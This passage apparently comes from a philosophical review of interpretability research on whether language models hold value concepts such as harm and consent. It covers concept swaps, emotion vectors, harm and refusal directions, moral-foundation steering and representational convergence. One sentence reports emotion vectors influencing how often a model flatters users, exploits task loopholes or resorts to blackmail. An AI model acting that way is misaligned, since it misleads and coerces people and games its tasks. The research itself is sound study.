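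To test how broadly a swap affected the model's answers, the researchers made the same swap under several different questions. With "France" exchanged for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The correct answer for the new item became the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials (40 per cent), and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, like the one about spiders, swaps succeeded in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

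Even a 40 per cent success rate is good evidence that these directions have a broad inferential role, because a swap that merely disrupted the model would hardly ever produce the right answer for a different country. The failures are harder to interpret. They were most common when the original concept showed up only weakly in the lens, which may mean the model was using some other representation of it.

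In another experiment, the feature's role was limited: it determined what the model said about a passage's language, but not which language the model wrote in. The model read passages in Spanish while the researchers replaced its "Spanish" feature with "French". Asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Asked for the currency before the euro, it answered "franc" instead of "peseta". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence.

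If value concepts work the same way, a harm feature could control a model's answers to questions about harm while a separate, more automatic process determines whether it writes dangerous code. The researchers raise a similar possibility, that a harmful habit could become so well practised that it no longer involves anything the lens can detect. The lens also gives only a list of single tokens. Consent depends on who agreed to what, and a list could include "surgeon", "patient" and "agreed" without showing that.

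### Emotion features and preferences

Concepts of countries mostly affect factual answers, whereas value concepts should also affect choices. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested whether emotion concepts affect choices in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories in which characters felt one of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text.

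An emotion vector made this way might respond only to emotional vocabulary. To check, the researchers used a sentence in which a user reports taking some number of milligrams of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, for back pain. When they changed only the number, from safe doses to dangerous ones, the activation of the emotion vectors also changed. A vector that detected only menacing words would not have responded to the change, because the sentence contains none.

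They then asked the model to choose between the two activities in every pair from a list of 64, and used its choices to calculate Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activation of the "blissful" vector on an activity's description had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's score, and activation of the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74.

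To test whether the vectors affect preferences or only correlate with them, Sofroniew and colleagues added each vector to the model's activations while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen two activities equally often, a gain of 212 points for one would lead the model to choose it about 77 per cent of the time, and a loss of 303 points about 15 per cent. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector correlated at 0.85 with the vector's original correlation with preference.

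This is strong evidence of a practical role, but it doesn't show which step in that role the researchers changed. Suppose they add the "hostile" feature while the model reads "format data into tables". The model might now represent the task as unpleasant, or it might represent the same dull task and be more averse to it. Steering along the harm direction could likewise make a model believe that a cake is dangerous, or make it object to a cake it believes is safe.

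The vectors also respond to whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, whether it belongs to a user, a character or the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors influence how often the model flatters users, exploits loopholes in its tasks or resorts to blackmail. One representation therefore helps the model describe people and decide what to do, as value concepts do for people.

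### What refusal depends on

In chat models, the most studied practical effect of the concept of harm is refusal. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, partly by comparing activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, even when the model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A few tokens later, after the formatting that ends the user's turn, they cluster by whether the model will refuse.

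Their interventions also revealed which way the influence runs. Pushing a harmless request along either direction makes models refuse it, although in the cake experiment only the harm direction changed the judgement of harm. We should expect this if the model moves from "this is harmful" to "I won't help", since a person who declines to help with something doesn't conclude from this that it is harmful.

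The link from detecting harm to refusing may be weaker in other models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers in much the same way across languages, but refuses more readily in some languages than in others. The change in activations that accompanies refusal is nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer. When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10, its effect faded before reaching the output.

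In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked, mainly in OLMo-3, what a refusal depends on and whether a moral judgement depends on the same things. He found directions for moral content by contrasting moral with neutral sentences from three collections of stories, fables and everyday judgements. He then took matched pairs of requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. Replacing activations from one request with those from the other moved the model's state along a refusal direction and a second direction that separates approval from disapproval. Finally, he restricted the replacement to a few moral directions at a time and measured how much of the full effect remained.

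| Moral directions replaced | Share of the full effect on moral judgement | Share of the full effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Larger sets of directions accounted for more of the effect on judgement, up to about two-thirds. The effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions, at about the level that a single harm direction produced (0.33). About three-quarters of what moved refusal lay outside the moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm but not on most of the other moral content that the model uses in its judgements.

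The evidence for this contrast is limited. It comes from 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. He measured shifts in internal states rather than actual refusals, which are rare in OLMo-3. Even among the requests with the most harmful intent, the model refused only about 17 per cent.

Not all the other models follow this pattern. In Llama-3.1, the moral directions accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, so refusal in that model seems to draw on moral content broadly. The result for Qwen2.5 was inconclusive, and for a fourth model, GPT-OSS, he had only correlations. He treats OLMo-3 as the one causal test and the other models as a check on consistency. But the Llama result came from the same kind of replacement, so it is evidence against a general claim and should get as much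 weight as the OLMo-3 result.

Harm also explains less of OLMo-3's refusals than his conclusion suggests. Replacing the harm direction alone accounted for only 0.33 of the effect on refusal. The other two-thirds might come from the request's topic or phrasing.

Reblitz-Richardson regards the narrow basis of refusal as a sign of shallow training, and hopes that future training can make refusal depend on more of what the model knows about morality. That would not always be an improvement. A request for a story about a disloyal friend has plenty of moral content, but a model has no reason to refuse it. The unexplained two-thirds is more worrying, because it suggests that something other than represented harm often determines whether a model refuses.

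### Moral foundations and ten values

Two other projects tested a wider range of value concepts. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found directions for five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 models, using about 200 scenarios for each foundation and breaches of mere convention for comparison. They then pushed each model along each direction while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose and fell roughly in proportion to the push. This count is somewhat inflated because they had chosen, for each model, the layer at which answers responded best.

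The same pushes also changed answers to questionnaires about general values and political ideology. The changes matched the pattern psychologists find in people, where valuing loyalty, authority and sanctity tends to go with conservatism. This could mean that the model's concept of authority is connected to other concepts as it is in people. But the model was also trained on a lot of text about what conservatives and liberals believe, so a push towards authority might just make it answer as a certain kind of person would. In that case, the direction represents a type of respondent.

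Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for narrower features. In one Llama model, some of the features for care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Pushing along the ten sparse features closest to a foundation's direction usually changed the answers at least as much as pushing along the direction itself. What looks like a single feature for harm may therefore be several, which is a problem for Lewis's requirement that one thing fit a concept's role better than anything else.

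Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, studied ten values, including equality, integrity, curiosity and courage, in six smaller open models. They trained probes only on abstract discussions of each value, and the probes also detected the value in descriptions of events. For example, children who spend hours deciphering a diary found in an attic show curiosity, even if the text never uses the word. They then pushed the models along the probes' directions in three tasks:

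- judging whether an abstract passage is relevant to the value;
- judging whether an event is relevant to it;
- choosing between two actions, such as searching for treasure and going home safely.

The pushes changed judgements about events and choices between actions, but had no clear effect on judgements about abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may work as stable anchors in the model. A simpler explanation, which their analysis supports, is that the models were already almost certain about the abstract passages. Suppose a push adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer (the logarithm of the odds in its favour). A probability of 50 per cent then rises to 73 per cent, but a probability of 99 per cent rises only to 99.6 per cent. The researchers had removed the most one-sided cases from the other two tasks, so the comparison was uneven.

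It is also unclear whether these directions represent values or topics. Another model, GPT-4o, produced the training labels by scoring how strongly each word brought the value to mind. A report of unequal pay brings equality to mind as much as a report of equal pay does. Making a topic more prominent could lead a model to pick the action connected with it. To show that a direction represents equality as a value, researchers would need cases where both options concern equality but only one promotes it.

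### When triggers and effects come apart

People usually label a feature by what activates it, then expect strengthening or removing it to have a matching effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent these effects are by removing the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recording how the scores for every possible next token changed. If the feature has a consistent effect, the changes should point in roughly the same direction each time.

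The study compared two groups of features. "Value-like" features hold information such as which country a city is in ("value" here doesn't mean moral value). "Pointer-like" features help with an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Consistent effects were rare in both groups. Only 5 of the 7,715 value-like features with enough data had a single consistent direction of effect in one type of sparse autoencoder, compared with 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in a third. Only 3 of the 239 pointer-like features had one.

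The pointer-like features still affected the model's performance. In one task, the model had to find certain words in a prompt and produce the label that the prompt assigned to them. Removing nine features together cut its accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

These results make it risky to assume that steering a well-labelled feature will change a model's words predictably. They are weaker evidence against the idea that features have roles, because Hoang and colleagues measured consistency at the level of tokens, and a role consists of inferences. The same role can change token scores in different ways. Replacing "France" with "China" promotes "Beijing" after one question and "Asia" after another. Similarly, a consent feature should promote "yes" when someone asks whether a surgeon may operate, and "no" when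 someone asks whether the operation would wrong the patient. To test whether a feature's effects are orderly, one therefore has to say in advance which inferences the concept supports.

Some of the gap between what triggers a feature and what the feature does is real, however. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work that distinguished features that mainly capture patterns in the input from features that have a recognisable effect on the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example. The researchers built a vector for each of various concepts from the model's activations on prompts about it, then split each vector into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. In a task where the model thought of an item and then named it, swapping the lens parts of two concepts brought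 the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the remainders were swapped.

A probe could easily respond to the much larger remainder. It would then detect the concept almost perfectly, but we would learn very little from it about the state that controls the model's output.

### Which part of a divided role is the concept of harm

In these models, the role that philosophers treat as single seems to be spread over several features. One direction responds to harmful requests and changes answers about harm. Moral judgement draws on a broader set of directions. Refusal in OLMo-3 depends partly on the harm direction and largely on something else. If a developer reports that "the harm feature" survived an update, it matters which of these they checked.

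Lewis's method would identify the concept with whatever best fits the description. For harm, that is probably the direction Zhao and colleagues found, because it responds to harmful requests whether or not the model refuses them, and it changes what the model says about harm. A weak connection to refusal or other conduct shouldn't disqualify a harm feature, because a model, like the indifferent toxicologist, can have the concept without acting on it.

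The same reasoning is more problematic for "wrong". If practical role is essential to that concept, a direction that changes a model's moral verdicts but never affects its conduct may represent only what people call wrong. The OLMo-3 result doesn't show that a direction has no effect on conduct, because refusing is only one way to act on a moral judgement. A model could also add a warning, suggest a safer alternative or ask what the user intends, so an experiment would have to measure these too.

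Another answer is that the concept is the whole arrangement of features, since role theory doesn't require a concept to be in one place. But then an intervention on any single direction tests only part of the concept, and the parts can conflict. Suppose a model's answers about a drug dose depend on its harm direction, while its willingness to recommend the dose depends on how confident the user sounds. We could describe this as one concept of harm that the model applies badly, or as two concepts, only one of which is about harm. The first description suggests strengthening the connection between the parts, and the second suggests training the model's recommendations on different cases.

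None of these experiments distinguishes harm from disapproval, but interventions might. Researchers could push a harmless request along the harm direction, then ask the model separately whether the request could injure anyone and whether people would object to it. If the feature represents injury, the model should become more likely to answer yes to both, since people usually object to injuries. If it represents disapproval, the second answer should change much more than the first, because people object to many things that injure nobody, such as crude poems. The cake experiment used only one question, about "harm", a word that goes with both injury and disapproval.

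### Whether strong interventions reveal ordinary roles

Steering may put a model into a state that no prompt would produce, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence of what the feature normally does. Similarly, pressing on a closed eye makes people see light, though the eye's function isn't to detect pressure. Sofroniew and colleagues added steering vectors half as long as a typical activation. At that strength, a typical activation that started at right angles to the "blissful" vector would end with a cosine similarity to it of about 0.45, which is a large change in a space with thousands of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their steering stopped working when it became very strong.

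One safeguard is to compare a push with random pushes of the same size, which has already cast doubt on a result about harm. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the kind of test used in the cake experiment on two models. A push along the harm direction reversed 33 per cent of replies from Qwen2.5-14B and, at first, 23 per cent from Llama-3.1-8B. But when the Llama test was rerun with random pushes of the same size as a control, the harm direction reversed no replies and moved them towards "safe". Harm and refusal may therefore be separate in more models than those in which the harm direction can reverse replies.

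An intervention is better evidence of a feature's ordinary role when its effects match what happens without intervention. For the emotion vectors, the 0.85 correlation means that the emotions most closely associated with the model's preferences beforehand also tended to change those preferences most when added. An arbitrary disruption would be unlikely to reproduce that order. The result may still depend less on particular emotions than on a general contrast between pleasant and unpleasant, since "blissful" and "hostile" are at opposite ends of that contrast.

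Replacing part of an activation with values from a real prompt avoids excessive strength, but it can create combinations that never occur naturally. When researchers exchange "France" for "China" in the lens directions, most of what the model represents about France stays in place. This conflict may explain some of the failed swaps. Doubling the strength raised the number of successes from 76 to 101, possibly by overriding the conflict. The additional successes are better evidence of what the direction can make the model say than of what it usually contributes.

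A more informative test would push a feature no further than ordinary prompts move it. Researchers could measure how much a harm feature changes when the dose in a user's message rises from safe to dangerous. They could then keep the safe dose, push the feature by the same amount, and see whether the model gives the warning it would have given for the dangerous dose. If it does, the feature probably helps produce such warnings in ordinary use. If the warning appears only after a push ten times as large, the model probably relies on other features to recognise an overdose.

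## Evidence from comparing models with each other and with people

A feature in one model may behave as it does because of an accident, such as the model's random starting weights or the habits of one company's raters. If separately trained models develop the same feature, such accidents become poor explanations, and fewer interpretations of the feature remain. If people also arrange the same cases in the same way, it is more plausible that the model shares our concept.

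### Comparing distances

Two models may have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers can't compare their activations entry by entry. In representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, they instead measure the distance between every pair of concepts in each system and correlate the two sets of distances. Churchland similarly compared distances in his reply to Fodor and Lepore.

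Suppose system A rates acts by how badly they injure someone, with murder at 10, assault at 7, an insult at 2 and a gift at 0. System B rates them by how strongly people object, with murder at 10, assault at 9, an insult at 4 and a gift at 0.

| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder, assault | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Murder, insult | 8 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
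| Murder, gift | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Assault, insult | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Assault, gift | 7 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Insult, gift | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The ranks differ by one for four of the six pairs, so the squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's formula for the correlation between ranks then gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} \approx 0.89$$

One system's concept is about injury and the other's is about objections, but a researcher who saw only this correlation might conclude that they share a concept. Replacing assault with confident bad advice about a drug dose (7 for injury, 1 for objection) and the insult with a crude poem (1 for injury, 6 for objection) lowers the correlation to −0.03. The method can therefore separate the two readings if the researcher includes cases like these.

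### The Platonic hypothesis and its recalibration

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim about convergence. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representations become more similar. They suggested that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal forms. If they are right, capable models might share a concept of harm because the world has a structure that any good learner would find.

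One of their measures used 1,024 captioned images. It finds the ten nearest neighbours of each image in a vision model and the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model, then calculates how much the two sets overlap. Other measures are global, meaning they compare all the similarities among items at once.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a model's size can inflate such scores. When activations have many dimensions and the sample is small, even unrelated representations get a positive score on global measures. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and recalculated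 the best match many times. They then treated the score that only about 5 per cent of these shuffles exceed, $\tau$, as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.25, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20. Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On one global measure, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by overlap among nearest neighbours. They concluded that models are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

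Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a small collection, a photograph of a car and its caption can have the same neighbours because there are few other cars. In a larger one, the photograph's neighbours in the vision model may be cars in the same pose, while the caption's neighbours in the language model may be captions that name the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the collection, which suggests that the models share broad categories.

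Global convergence remains an open question. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the weaker trend after calibration can come from correcting a best match over many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the upward trend remained after calibration. They also attribute at least part of the drop in larger collections to the ten nearest neighbours lying closer to the item as the collection grows.

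Agreement on broad categories does little to identify a value concept. Two models could both place poisoning near stabbing and far from gardening, whether they represent harm or disapproval. A tester needs to know whether bad advice about a dose lies nearer to poisoning or to good advice, and agreement is weakest on details like this.

### Comparisons with people

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave language models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the matching word. Models that got more than 70 per cent right arranged the concepts in similar ways, while those below 50 per cent differed much more from one another. In LLaMA3-70B, similarities between concepts correlated at 0.78 with people's similarity ratings, compared with 0.46 for an older type of word representation. The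 model's distances between concepts also correctly predicted, in 52 per cent of cases, which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out, against 33 per cent for guessing.

Most of these concepts were of objects, so the results may not carry over to harm or consent. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that the match between people and models depends implicitly on how concrete words are. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied how context moves a word's representation in 23 models. They compared a neutral prompt with prompts that drew attention to, for example, the feelings a word evokes. The more abstract the word, the more the direction of its movement tended to differ from the average. Some of this pattern was shared across models, since the movements in one helped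 to predict those in another. Comparing representations of "consent" in a single context could therefore miss much of how models handle the concept.

Several studies do test value words. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones, such as benevolence and achievement, on opposite sides. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports that ten value directions inside a language model form clusters that fit this theory, and that two dimensions capture 72.5 per cent of the variation among them. In *Steering Geometry* (2026), the directions for compatible values are similar, while those for conflicting values have low or negative similarity.

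This is good evidence that models learn how values relate to one another, but they could learn it from the way people write. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports recovering Schwartz's dimensions from the text of survey questions alone.

Evidence about moral foundations is mixed. Yu and colleagues tested their directions on Reddit posts that people labelled by foundation, and found that models distinguish the foundations much as people do. This arrangement emerged in pretraining, and later training changed parts of it. In Reblitz-Richardson's models, by contrast, the most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which Moral Foundations Theory puts in different groups. He attributes the arrangement to the statistics of the training text. His three models came from one developer and had comparable training data, so it is unsurprising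 that they agree with one another.

All these studies locate values relative to other values. They can show that harm is closer to unfairness than to disloyalty, but a concept of disapproval might have much the same neighbours.

### When one agent's concept must be available to another

Similarity scores describe how alike two systems happen to be. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, instead proved when one agent can be sure that another has the information needed to reconstruct its concept. Their two imaginary agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They may explain these predictions with different latent variables, which are quantities that an agent infers rather than observes. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

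- **Mediation.** Once Alice knows $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells her nothing more about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy.** Alice can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. We can find it by measuring either of two distant regions, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the detailed motion of molecules in the other.

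If Alice's variable is a natural latent, and Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, then hers is a function of his:

$$\Lambda_A = f(\Lambda_B)$$

Bob's variable must carry everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, because otherwise they would still be informative about each other once he knew it. Alice can read her variable from either part alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must contain it. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that this is guaranteed only if Alice can read her variable from either part. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable, so Alice's must be recoverable from each.

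The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. For example, Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If she knew the bias, she would learn nothing about one batch from the other, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

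The median from the first batch satisfies redundancy only approximately, because the second batch's median is occasionally different. After Carol has seen the second batch, her average uncertainty about the first median is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the two medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That range covers 6 per cent of the possibilities, and the uncertainty within it is about one bit, so the overall average should be roughly 0.06 bits.

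The theorem adds the error in mediation to twice the error in redundancy:

$$0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

An agent who thinks about the coin in terms of its bias can therefore recover Carol's median with very little uncertainty. Carol can't recover the bias from her median with the same certainty, because a majority of heads fits a bias of 0.6 as well as one of 0.9. The median satisfies redundancy but not mediation.

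### Whether harm and consent qualify

A specific injury can come close to being a natural latent. If a patient has broken her leg, both an X-ray and her walk reveal it, and once we know the details of the fracture, neither helps much to predict the other. Mediation fails for harm in general, because if we know only that an accident harmed her, the X-ray still helps to predict which leg she will favour.

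Harm is more like Carol's median, a coarse summary that anyone with detailed enough knowledge of injuries could work out. But this requires both parts of the world to reveal the harm. If a dose slowly damages the kidneys, the damage may show up in a blood test long before the patient feels unwell. Even a model with the information to work out what is harmful may never do so, or may never use the result.

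Consent is a worse candidate for a natural latent. A patient may sign a form and seem calm whether she understood the risks or her relatives had threatened her, so neither the form nor her manner reveals whether she consented. Disapproval may be a better candidate than either. Two raters' comments on an offensive answer will usually both reveal that people object to it, and once we know how strongly people object, one comment may barely help us predict the other. If so, natural latents could favour reading the model's concept as disapproval, which a developer hopes to rule out.

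Another obstacle is the theorem's assumption that the agents make the same predictions. A person and a model might agree about what a doctor's letter will say but disagree about what the drug will do, and the guarantee covers only what they agree on. Training may make their predictions somewhat more alike. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that pressure to predict consistently can push models of the same environment towards a shared internal structure, although their architecture limits this. But developers most need a guarantee where a model knows more than its raters, and in those cases their predictions will differ. Two agents could also agree on every prediction and still disagree about how much a surgeon ought to have told a patient.

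### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Models that give the same answers may reach them in different ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. The paper treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

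They create variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter to the task. They then take two variants of one model and one of the other, and check whether the two from the same model have activations more similar to each other than to the third's. If the models use the same algorithm, this should happen only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

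Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They designed four methods that sorted the numbers and two that counted, and made 100 networks for each method. Networks that used the same method scored high when compared with each other. Networks that used different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with networks that counted.

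They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives a drink. Earlier researchers had found that the families use different mechanisms for this. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

Two models could likewise agree about which requests are harmful but use quite different mechanisms to decide. If two models scored high on this test, a tester could apply findings about one to the other. But any mistake about what the mechanism represents would carry over too, since one mechanism can have several possible contents. The test also requires researchers to know which parts of a model matter to the task, and the XOR experiment found 85 circuits that each performed the whole task.

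### Distinctions without a human counterpart

Models might also converge on a concept that people don't have. *Xeno-Interpretability* uses the term "xeno-representation" for an internal distinction with no adequate human counterpart, and gives an imagined representation X as an example. Xeno-representations resemble the alien content that Cappelen and Dever describe, but the paper emphasizes what researchers could learn about them by experiment.

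Another imagined feature responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly describes these cases, but the model might be tracking something more exact. The paper suggests looking for features that researchers can find repeatedly and that have stable effects, but that they keep labelling differently.

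The paper proposes a research programme but gives no confirmed example. Part of its case is the mathematical argument that a system with infinitely many possible states has more properties than there are finite descriptions. As the paper acknowledges, this shows only that indescribable distinctions are possible. Most of them would be arbitrary divisions that no model uses.

Its point about research methods is more persuasive. Researchers usually build probes and steering directions from a label or contrast they chose, so these methods are bound to find mostly familiar concepts. Their success is therefore weak evidence that models contain only familiar concepts. A direction labelled "harm" could represent a less familiar distinction that happens to match harm on the researchers' examples. Finding it in ten models would show that the distinction is common among them, but not that it is the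 human concept of harm.

### Why agreement among similar models is weak evidence

The models' training data explains convergence more simply than a common reality does. Today's models learn from photographs, text and code that people made, selected and described for human purposes. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the idea that internal structures align across different kinds of data, but rejects the Platonic explanation for this alignment as unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that without a standard for what gives a representation its content, researchers may mistake spurious correlations for genuine representation.

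For value concepts, shared data could produce a shared mistake. If the text that models learn from mentions harm mostly where someone objects to it, every model that learns from it could end up with a concept of what people object to. Suppose a tester considers the harm and disapproval readings equally likely, then finds that five models arrange moral cases alike. If this agreement had a 95 per cent chance of occurring on the harm reading and a 90 per cent chance on the disapproval reading, the probability of the harm reading becomes

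$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 0.51$$

Five more models trained on the same text would add very little evidence, just as five more newspapers add little evidence for a story if they all reprint the same agency report.

Agreement with people has a similar weakness, because the ratings and labels are people's judgements. A model that represents what people would call harmful should match those judgements at least as well as a model that represents harm, and better where people are wrong.

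Agreement between models is more informative when they differ in whatever might have caused a shared mistake. Suppose one developer's raters approved of confident but dangerous medical advice, while another developer's clinician raters gave it low scores. If both models' harm features respond strongly to such advice, the features probably don't track the raters' approval. The models might still share a mistake from pretraining, and researchers would need models trained on substantially different text to test for that.

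## What a test of value learning can establish

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that respects patients' consent, and a developer reports that its model has learned to do so. The developer could be making any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model has a concept that sorts cases as people do | Its answers about cases, and probes tested on examples unlike those they learned from |
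| The concept is the intended one | Cases where rival concepts lead to different results, interventions on the feature, and records of training |
| The concept governs the model's choices | What the model does in realistic tasks, and whether changing the feature changes what it does |
| The model will extend the concept to new cases as people would on reflection | Kinds of case that training and earlier tests left out, and how the model reasons about them |

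A model could meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, the concept "the patient said yes" correctly sorts most operations by whether the patient consented, but it isn't the concept of consent. A model with the right concept could still ignore it when choosing what to do, or could act on it reliably in familiar cases but fail in one that nobody had considered.

### Why a person's concepts matter for inferring their values

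Many methods of value learning infer people's values from their actions. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers which outcomes a person finds rewarding. It usually assumes that the person knows how their surroundings work and only occasionally makes a mistake. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, show how this assumption can lead it to infer the wrong values.

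In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through some buildings. The buildings are unlocked, but she thinks they are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows they are unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

Rane and colleagues simulated this with three mazes, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks with gaps that a walker could pass through. In the hardest scenario, the walker preferred pink but treated every block as solid, so it reached pink in only one maze. A program that inferred only the walker's preferences gave the wrong answer, yellow, with high confidence. A second program also inferred whether the walker understood the gaps, and it identified the preference correctly.

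A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose walkers go to the wrong goal one time in ten. If the walker understands the gaps, one visit to pink and two to yellow favour a preference for yellow by 9 to 1:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.1} = 9$$

But a walker who prefers pink and doesn't understand the gaps should go to pink in the first maze and yellow in the other two, as this one did. The probability of these visits is then 0.9³, or 0.729. If both preferences are equally likely beforehand, and the walker is equally likely to understand the gaps or not, the probability of a preference for pink rises from 10 to 82 per cent.

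People seem to reason in a similar way. Rane and colleagues showed the routes to 100 participants. In the hardest scenario, 70 per cent identified the preference correctly, and at least 98 per cent did in each of the other three. Participants' judgements correlated at 0.970 with the program that considered the walker's understanding, and at 0.757 with the program that inferred only preferences. Each correlation comes from only four scenarios, so the difference between them is weak evidence. The second program's confident mistake is more informative.

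The paper also gives an upper limit on how much reward a learner could lose by ignoring the walker's understanding. If $T$ describes where each step really leads and $\tilde{T}$ describes where the walker thinks it leads, then

$$\text{loss} \leq \frac{\gamma \, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \times \max \|T - \tilde{T}\|_1$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count, and the last factor measures the largest disagreement about where a step leads. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the limit on the loss by 110, but a high limit doesn't show that large losses occur. If the walker mistakes a door for a wall, the last factor is 2, so with $\gamma$ at 0.9 the limit is 180 times $R_{\max}$. Two ways of acting can't differ by more than 20 times $R_{\max}$ in total discounted reward, so in this case the formula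 doesn't rule out any possible loss.

Rane and colleagues call the walker's problem a difference in concepts, but it could equally be a false belief. Alice presumably knows what a locked door is but is wrong about which doors are locked. If holists are right, there may be no sharp line between the two. Either way, the same action can express different values depending on how the person understands the situation. For example, a patient who signs a consent form for an operation because she thinks it confirms her address hasn't shown that she wants the operation.

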